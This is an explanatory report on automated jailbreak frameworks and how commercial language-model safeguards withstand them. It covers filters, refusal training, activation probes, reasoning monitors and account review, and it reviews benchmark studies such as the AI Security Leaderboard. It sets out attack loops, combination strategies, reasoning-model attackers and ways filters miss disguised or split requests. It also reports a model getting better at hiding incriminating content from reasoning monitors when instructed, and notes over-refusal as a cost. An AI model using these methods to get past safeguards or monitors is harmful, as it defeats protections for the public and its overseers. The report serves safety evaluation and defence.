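# Automated jailbreak frameworks against commercial language models, and what they mean for safety filters

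## What is a jailbreak, and which safeguards does it have to defeat?

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past the safeguards a developer has put around an AI language model. Language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to text, and many now also write and run code for users. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a chemist or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a thief, so developers use refusal training, automated filters, monitoring, and limits on who may use what as safeguards. A jailbreak framework is software that searches for jailbreaks by generating, trying and scoring many candidates with little human effort.

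Developers have not found a good way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two reasons. The biology that lets a model assist with vaccine work could also help someone modify a pathogen, and a model can assemble a dangerous capability from pieces of training material that are each harmless. Commercial models therefore keep much of the capability, and a jailbreak can work because refusal training changes only how they behave on the surface.

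### One request, several checks

A hosted model runs on machines the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet through a chat page or a programming interface (API). When a user asks such a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it, what the user is allowed to do depends first on their account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a program that lets vetted security specialists do more than the general public can. The request then goes through a series of checks, whose number and order differ between companies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes one such series layer by layer.

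An input filter, which developers also call a safety classifier, is normally a second, smaller AI system that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. OpenAI's system first runs a fast, crude test of whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and sends only those that do to a slower model for a closer look. The conversation can continue after a filter flags a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's general-access model Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. For biology requests, Anthropic has used Opus 5 as the fallback.

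A filter that reads prompts can miss a harmful request disguised as encoded text or as a picture of text. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a user can split a malicious request into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts. Even an undisguised request can be hard to judge, because security professionals write exploits as part of authorized tests. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and under what authorization. A filter cannot check either from the prompt alone.

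A prompt that gets through reaches the model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, then use feedback from people or other AI systems to reward replies that follow the rules. This layer works on the meaning of a request, since the model has to interpret a request to answer it. It fails when the request comes in a form the training did not prepare it for, whether rephrased, split into steps, or set in an unfamiliar context. When OpenAI measured refusals alone on severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, responded safely 94.3% of the time. The next flagship reached 99.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). More refusal training also has a drawback, because an overcautious model turns away ordinary medical questions.

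Some monitors read the model's reasoning, the working notes that current models write before they answer and that the user never sees. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because signs of unsafe compliance may appear in the reasoning before they appear in the reply, and may be legible there even when the reply is encoded. These signs can become harder to find, though. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

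A different kind of monitor reads activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces each word. A small classifier called a probe can learn which activation patterns accompany harmful content. Probes need little compute, add very little delay, and can flag an exchange even when the prompt and the reply both look harmless. In GPT-5.6 Sol and the lower-cost Terra, a suspicious pattern pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then resumes or stops. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, has no such layer. Probes may miss cases unlike their training examples, and each new version of a model generally needs a new set of probes.

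The output filter is the last safeguard, and it checks the model's reply before the user sees it. It can catch harmful instructions written in plain language even when the user disguised the request. Harmful content is harder to detect when the reply uses a cipher or roundabout wording, or when the content is spread over many turns and the filter reads only the latest one.

OpenAI published the recall of its monitoring system, meaning the share of risky examples it flags, on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, checks on prompts caught 87.7%, checks on replies caught 89.7%, and the system overall caught 94.8%. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If all three figures in each domain refer to the same examples, and the two checks missed examples independently, together they would catch about 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The real system falls well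 short of that in cybersecurity, which suggests that when one check misses an example, the other tends to miss it too. Adding layers helps much less when they miss the same examples. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

Account review happens afterward. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries to catch operations that look harmful only in aggregate. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes human review, and can restrict or ban those accounts. The results can also change how the live system treats an account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), higher-risk accounts get a model that refuses more and monitors that use more context.

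Review cannot take back an answer that the user already has, and it depends on keeping records. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 so that it could study and fix jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this change carries "real costs" with customers. A patient user can still combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, a tactic OpenAI lists in its threat model for Astra.

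### Where the word stops

Not all companies define "jailbreak" the same way. In its system cards, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that circumvent refusal training, and it runs its standard jailbreak tests on the model alone, with the production filters off. Anthropic counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. The difference matters when someone claims to have broken a commercial model, because the output filter may still block the response to a prompt that defeats refusal training. The broader definition is more useful for commercial products, where an attack succeeds only if the harmful answer reaches the user.

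Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking, but the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. A third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them follows them instead of the user's. The terms overlap because OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override instructions from the company or developer that take priority over their own.

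Stealing a model means copying its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It doesn't require a clever prompt, and the defenses are ordinary computer security measures, such as access controls, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data. Someone who holds the weights, or who can use a developer's fine-tuning service, can also retrain the model instead of changing the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo safety training. Anthropic, which publishes Claude's system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), also excludes tricks for revealing them from its cyber jailbreak program.

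### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic set out three grades of jailbreak, based on what they unlock. It did so after a reported jailbreak had led to US export controls and the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block harmful requests, ambiguous requests, and some that are probably fine, which it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request from the safety margin through, or occasionally an ambiguous one, and so yields little that the company was worried about. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behavior, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

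At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but expected someone would probably find one eventually. It suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its strategy was to keep easy jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones difficult to find.

Sorting jailbreaks this way is reasonable, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in doing so at the time, because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that the effort rises exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. If each prompt has a 90% chance of getting through, an attacker will get fifty in a row past the safeguards only about once in 200 tries, and the failed attempts will accumulate in the logs. A universal jailbreak spares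 the attacker most of that effort and most of those logged failures.

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak sets no numerical threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls an attack universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues tested their finalist attacks on 72 requests per domain, which puts the threshold at about 54 successes. A fixed threshold lets outsiders count jailbreaks and compare models. It also makes "universal" narrower than it sounds, since a technique that works only on requests about explosives still qualifies. A developer who says nobody has found a universal jailbreak and a tester who counts them may therefore be using different definitions.

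### Hosted models and released weights

People who attack a commercial model normally have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and see replies but can't see anything else, such as the model's weights or the scores inside its filters. Official testers often get more access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute and four private red-teaming organizations read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see classifier labels in real time, neither of which a real attacker would have. A jailbreak found under those conditions proves that a vulnerability exists, but it is weaker evidence of how long an outsider would need to find it.

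Every prompt to a hosted model passes through servers the provider controls, so the provider can watch for attacks and change its defenses without asking users to install anything. After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also led to more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks similar ones.

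None of these safeguards works once a developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download. The people running such an open-weight model choose which filters to install, if any. The developer cannot review logs or recall the copies, and an attacker can interfere with the generation process directly or retrain the model. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI drafted many of their harmful test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Jailbreaking a hosted model is therefore most worthwhile when it can do something that the downloadable ones cannot.

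### From hand to software

Someone looking for a jailbreak by hand writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries something else. An automated framework splits this work between an attacker and a judge. The attacker, a program or another language model, proposes prompts to the model under attack, called the target. The judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each reply counts as a success. This lets the search run for longer than a person would have the patience to continue. Timm and colleagues sampled from more than 100 million variants, made by combining 67 techniques, most of them already public. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, about eighty years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Nobody reads every reply at that volume, so the accuracy of a framework's success count depends on its judge.

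## How do automated frameworks find attacks that work on a particular model?

In most automated frameworks the attacker, target and judge work in a loop, and the judge's score for one reply influences the attacker's next prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version called PAIR, in which one language model attacks another. After a failed attempt, the attacking model receives its prompt, the target's reply and the score, plus the record of every earlier attempt. It then writes a new prompt and briefly assesses whether the new one is an improvement. The loop stops when the judge scores an attempt as successful or the attempts run out.

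PAIR sends each prompt to the target in a new conversation, so the target has no record of earlier attempts, even when the attacker has already learned from twenty refusals. A provider has to correct this imbalance outside the model, for example by reviewing an account's history.

The score can also steer the search in other ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats a wide range of attacks as variants of the same loop. In an evolutionary search, the program keeps promising prompts and has a language model vary them. In reinforcement learning, the program uses the score to update the attacking model's weights, so that model gets better at attacking this target. Gradient methods use the target's internal numbers to estimate which change to the prompt would help. People who write jailbreaks by hand follow the loop too. The paper reported in October 2025 that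 experts still routinely succeeded where existing automated attacks had failed. Automated search has trouble with text because a small change of wording can completely change a model's reply.

Using the same judge to guide the search and count the successes is risky, because an attacker that searches for high scores may find the judge's mistakes instead of real jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) therefore used one judge to guide the attacker and a different one to count successes afterward. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

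### Why an attack fits one model, and when it transfers

Automated frameworks tailor attacks to a model by using its responses to guide the search. In each round, they drop the prompts the model refused and build on those it partly answered, so the search moves toward gaps in that model's refusal training and filters. A model with different training has different gaps. Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a framework that keeps the best of several hundred candidates will keep some that succeeded by chance.

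Chao and colleagues compared transferred prompts with direct attacks on models from 2023 and early 2024. They sent other models prompts that had broken Vicuna, a small open-weight model. These prompts broke GPT-4 27% of the time and Google's Gemini Pro 25% of the time. When PAIR attacked the two models directly, it succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% of requests to Gemini Pro. The true gap is probably wider, because the transferred prompts covered only requests that had already worked on Vicuna, and those are likely to be the easier ones. Neither the direct attacks nor the transferred prompts worked on Claude 2.

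Transfer matters for commercial models because an attacker can develop prompts on a downloaded model, where no provider sees the failed attempts, and then send only the finished prompts to a hosted model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what determines whether this works. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

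Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on the original model, measured as its average score over the ten replies, helps predict whether it transfers to another model. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They measured similarity by feeding both models 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the two placed the same prompts close together in their internal representations. Among the 380 pairings, every highly similar pair fit this pattern, while dissimilar pairs varied a great deal.

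This correlation could have another cause, such as weak safety training in both models. Angell and colleagues therefore trained some models to imitate the harmless answers of others. The models became more similar and jailbreaks transferred between them better, which is good evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer. But these models all ran without a provider's filters. A prompt that transfers to the model inside a commercial product still has to get past filters that the attacker could not practice on.

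Defenders may be able to use transfer as well. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak written against a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters that also produced an unsafe reply from a model with 125 million. If that happened reliably, a provider could test a prompt on a small, inexpensive model before the main model answered it.

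### Four search strategies and five kinds of packaging

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, turns 30 published attacks into software that runs under the same conditions. It classifies each attack by how it searches for a prompt and how it packages the harmful request. The search strategies differ mainly in what they need from the target model.

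| Search strategy | What shapes the next prompt | What the search needs from the target | Attacks in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing: the framework builds one prompt, sometimes with a helper model | No replies before the finished prompt | 16 |
| Sampling | Random variation, with each try independent of the last | Usually many tries, and replies that show which one worked | 5 |
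| Selection without feedback | The framework's own history or stock of strategies | No replies to steer by | 3 |
| Optimization with the target in the loop | The target's earlier replies, usually with a judge's scores | Repeated queries and the reply to each | 6 |

All four strategies can work with black-box access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two levels of greater access, in which the attacker either also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words or has the entire model, including its weights. Gradient methods need the weights, so they can work on a closed commercial model only through transfer. Fang and colleagues left gradient methods out of their collection.

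These differences affect what a provider can notice. A single-pass attack may appear in the logs as one prompt. An attack that relies on the target's replies leaves a series of failed attempts there, and suspending the account cuts off those replies.

The second classification groups attacks by how the prompt presents the request. An attack can reword the request in ordinary language, set it inside a story, role or document, express it in a formal structure such as code, or disguise it in a form that the model has to decode. A fifth class combines several of these methods. Eleven of the 30 attacks use a story, role or document, and another eleven use disguise.

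Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge. The models ranged from the long-obsolete GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. On average, attacks that used feedback from the target model succeeded most often, at 60.3%, and selection without feedback succeeded least often, at 49.4%. The order varied by model. On GPT-4, feedback attacks averaged 71.5% and sampling 45.0%, but on GPT-5.1 sampling averaged 50.9% and feedback attacks 26.8%.

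In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues explain that feedback helps only when the target's refusals reveal something the search can use. This is plausible, since an attacker can't tell whether its attempts are getting closer if the model refuses them all in the same words. But the GPT-5.1 result supports the explanation only weakly. Two versions of a single sampling attack scored 94% and 90% on that model. The other three sampling attacks must have averaged about 23.5%, which is below the average for attacks that used feedback, so the order would not have reversed without that one attack.

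Across all ten models, attacks that packaged requests in formal structures succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 39.3% for attacks that reworded them. Formal structures succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to these attacks because developers train them to handle code and structured documents reliably. Only three of the 30 attacks used formal structures, so their averages are based on few methods.

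Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded about 9% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the ten models. Half of the attacks never worked on it, yet one succeeded 82% of the time, so a low average can hide an attack that usually works. The framework ran each attack afresh on every model instead of reusing finished prompts. The uneven results therefore show that whole attack methods, as well as individual prompts, can work on one model and fail on another.

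### Combining known techniques

A framework can produce new attacks by combining existing techniques. Of the 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues combined, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 change the text or its medium, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The 67 techniques can form 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs and 67 × 66 × 65 / 6 = 47,905 triples.

Some of these pairs and triples don't make sense. Timm and colleagues, for instance, allowed at most one text or media change per attack, because stacking several tends to produce prompts that the model cannot read. Larger combinations add more attacks than these exclusions remove. Each of the 21 additions can be present or absent, which alone gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, selections. That is how the total passes 100 million even after the exclusions. A list of 10,000 known prompts would cover at most one in 10,000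 of these combinations, and an attacker could still reword any prompt on the list.

Most of these combinations may not work at all. In tests on real models, some techniques made no difference to the success rate and others lowered it. Nobody has counted how many of the hundred million candidates are jailbreaks. There are too many candidates for a filter to memorize, but they share parts, so a filter that recognizes a technique, or the harmful request underneath it, can stop a large group of them at once.

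Providers block prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work poorly. They took ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums and wrote their own versions. In their account, the underlying mechanism carries over from one attack to the next. But on the Grok and Gemini models that their attacks broke, only some techniques raised the success rate across models and subjects. Others raised it in one case and had little effect or lowered it in another.

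Timm and colleagues' framework drew candidate attacks from the pool in advance and never rewrote one in response to the target, even when it sent a follow-up message. An adaptive search, which does rewrite attacks in response to a live model, is feasible for a handful of requests, but they judged it too expensive for their full set. They also note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where prepared attacks tend to stall. Withstanding their tests therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand an adaptive search.

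### From templates to attacking models

People wrote the earliest widely shared jailbreaks by hand, as templates with a space for any request. These templates spread easily but became less effective over time. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most successful templates from a public collection on then-current models. On average, the templates worked for 56% of requests on Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4, and none on Claude 2.

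In 2023, researchers began using algorithms to find jailbreaks. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string step by step, using the target model's weights to estimate which changes will help. Finding a string took about 256,000 queries per harmful request in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. The strings are usually meaningless to a human reader, and filters can detect them because they are so unlike ordinary language.

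PAIR appeared later the same year and replaced this calculation with a second language model. It produced readable prompts, needed no access to weights, and typically took a few dozen queries or fewer for each success. Its readable prompts also transferred better to some models. On GPT-4, 27% of the PAIR prompts that had broken Vicuna also worked, compared with 4% of GCG's, though GCG's did slightly better on GPT-3.5.

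More recently, AI agents have started to write the search program itself. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent revises an attack program, which then runs against several targets in a fixed test. Three judges score the replies, and the agent keeps or undoes the change depending on the scores. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed methods for attacking models with known weights that beat more than 30 earlier ones, mostly by recombining parts of those earlier methods.

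### Reasoning models as attackers

When one language model attacks another, success depends partly on the attacker's ability. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The targets included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025. They removed the attackers' safety training, since models with that training often refuse to write jailbreaks. Attack success rose almost in line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

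Panfilov and colleagues also found that scores in subjects such as psychology predicted attack success better than scores in science and mathematics, which is consistent with attacks that rely on persuasion. If the pattern holds, a model becomes easier to break as better attackers appear, even if the model itself doesn't change. However, four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their test scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them heavy safety training.

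In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used reasoning models, which plan in hidden notes before they reply, as attackers. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. All of these models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and the leading developers have since replaced them several times.

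Each attacker received written instructions and one harmful request to pursue, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin harmlessly and build up gradually. The attacker read each reply and decided what to write next, without guidance from a separate judge. Afterward GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored the replies from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. A reply earned a 5 only if it gave instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The experiment used 70 requests in seven categories and produced 25,200 replies.

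The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply from at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request was tried with 36 pairings over ten turns, which gave it 360 replies in which to succeed, so the figure is a poor guide to the chance that a given attacker will break a given model. The results for individual targets are more useful, although they still combine four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of the 70).

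The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top score on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B, also a large reasoning model, did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped pushing the target once an attack succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

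Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations caused the jailbreaks. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them. When they gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, only four of 900 replies (0.4%) reached the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the category. The second control tested only one non-reasoning attacker, so it cannot show that attackers need reasoning to succeed.

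Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts, but a non-expert using their method would need someone else to have written the attack instructions. When they told a model to jailbreak the target without further guidance, it did not appear able to do so. They developed the instructions that worked through extensive testing. These instructions suggested methods of persuasion, and the attacking models added little to them. The method therefore takes skill in writing the instructions rather than in conducting the conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues did not publish the instructions, but anyone who has them can reuse them on as many requests as they like.

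The study also warns of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models weakens the safeguards of older ones. Panfilov and colleagues' results partly support this, since better models were better attackers. But better models were also harder to attack, so the danger is greatest for older models still in use.

As a simple countermeasure, Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had sought or encouraged something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the 70 requests, only five of 900 prompts drew a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how many ordinary requests the models would refuse under the same instruction.

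## How well do commercial models withstand these frameworks?

Some commercial models resist automated jailbreaking far better than others. The most direct public comparison is FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, for which Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks against flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. Hundreds of those attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

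### The AI Security Leaderboard

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half ask for specific technical information with little or no legitimate use, and outside experts rated these for plausibility and harm. The other half are less technical but openly malicious. The attacks went through each developer's own API, so they had to get past any filters running there as well as the model's refusals.

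Trying every attack on every request and every model would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak attacks early. For each model and domain, they tried every attack on eight requests and kept those that worked on at least four. Those attacks then had to work on half of 24 new requests. Attacks that passed both rounds and worked on at least 54 of the full set of 72 requests counted as universal jailbreaks.

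A program created 1,000 of the attacks by randomly combining the 67 techniques. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose the other 500 combinations by hand.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
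| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 (estimated minimum) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 (estimated minimum) |

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This works out to a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

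Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no such average because none of the attacks tested on them worked, so Timm and colleagues estimated a minimum instead. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in the whole pool would work. An attacker should therefore expect to try more than 330 candidates to find one that works, if one exists at all. This minimum depends on how many attacks the testers tried and is the same for both models, so it can't show which of them is stronger.

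A real attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and the technical report separately estimates the cost of finding one. It assumes an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the average number of attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates tried. The estimate goes up when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to come across one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks.

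By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on any model. If an attacker skips the quick test on eight requests, the cost for Grok rises to between $719 and $954.

FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread therefore depends on the method. The $14,200 minimum is about 245 times Grok's simple average, but only about 15 times the typical cost for an attacker who skips the quick test. The order of Grok's domains also changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains when the attacker needs only one jailbreak. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting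 Timm and colleagues tried.

### Expert attacks, filters and missed successes

Expertise helped most against models whose safeguards were already weak. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert favored techniques with a good track record and left out those that seldom help, but didn't tailor attacks to either model. The resulting jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

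Expert and random attacks tended to succeed in the same places. Across the ten combinations of two models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. If so, a developer can use low-effort random testing to find where a skilled attacker is likely to succeed.

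The biology results suggest that filters placed in front of a model can help it withstand jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, all four services rejected at least 80% of biology requests before the model wrote anything. Gemini's and Grok's services rejected no explosives or cyberattack requests at that stage, and both models had universal jailbreaks in those two areas. But early rejection was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to withstand jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them on chemical requests even though its service rejected fewer than 3% of those requests early, while Grok did not, even though its service rejected 38.9%.

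Without a jailbreak, the models' refusals looked similar. The testers put each of the 360 requests directly to every model ten times. Grok complied at least once with 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. A buyer who tested these models only with direct requests would have seen little of the gap that the jailbreaks exposed.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An automated judge scored the replies, and people who checked 600 of its decisions found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If those errors fell evenly across requests, an attack that really worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% score needed to pass.

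Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros because the human reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen attack attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end found no successful jailbreaks. The testers checked whether the replies they counted were specific, relevant and compliant, but not whether they were correct.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard, which left out adaptive attacks, "a floor, not a clean bill of health."

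### Attacks that respond to the model

Some adaptive attacks got through to Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 with an open-source jailbreak framework, and added Fable 5.1 in a later round. The 7,826 harmful requests cover ten categories, including hate speech, misinformation, cybersecurity and child safety. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

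The framework used four families of attack. In tree search, an attacking model develops several lines of prompts at once and drops the weak ones. PAIR, described earlier, refines a prompt in response to refusals. One-shot persuasion rewords the request once, without feedback. Fixed disguises apply the same encoding or template to every request.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
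| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises almost never worked. Only 17 of 46,956 attempts succeeded against Fable 5. Tree search did best on all three models, although adapting to the replies may explain only part of its advantage. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker has seen any reply in the standard version of the method. Trying several prompts at once may explain much of its success. The PAIR figures are less certain than the others because those runs covered only some of the requests.

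Fable 5 returned text for only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from declining to answer. An empty reply is still a failed attack, so Fable 5's 5.02% success rate across all tree-search attempts is the better measure of how well it withstood the method. The 9.7% indicates what could happen if Anthropic made the model less cautious.

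Refusals can't explain why persuasion worked better against some models than others. Among attempts that drew a reply, it succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The size of the decline in resistance is uncertain because the attacks on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model. But a better attacker doesn't explain everything, because tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

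The framework produced 620 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5, although tree search failed on about 95% of the requests it tried against that model. Franco's description of the commercial models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" is therefore true in that a large enough campaign will find some successes, but it is too strong for any one request. The tests also did not reproduce the full set of safeguards around a deployed product, which could stop more attacks.

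### One key for many requests, or a search for each

FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is compatible with these successes. The leaderboard counts a single attack only if it works on three quarters of the requests in a domain. The Italian study's framework started a new search for each request, and the study counted each success separately.

An attack that works on 5% of requests has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing the leaderboard's first test, which requires success on at least four of eight requests, if each request is an independent try. A model could therefore have many small weaknesses and still show no universal jailbreaks. For example, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but tree search succeeded against it on 8.52% of the requests in the Italian study.

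The two studies also tested different kinds of requests. FAR.AI tested weapons and cyberattacks, the areas in which developers have put the most work into safeguards. Fable 5 was strong in cybersecurity in the Italian study too, with tree search succeeding on only 0.6% of requests. Its worst subcategory was misinformation, with a 21.7% attack success rate across tree search and persuasion combined. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%). The studies overlap most in testing fixed attacks on Fable 5, and both found that these attacks nearly always failed.

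The difference matters most for harm that takes many steps, such as a cyberattack, because a lucky search unlocks only one of them.

### The models of November 2026
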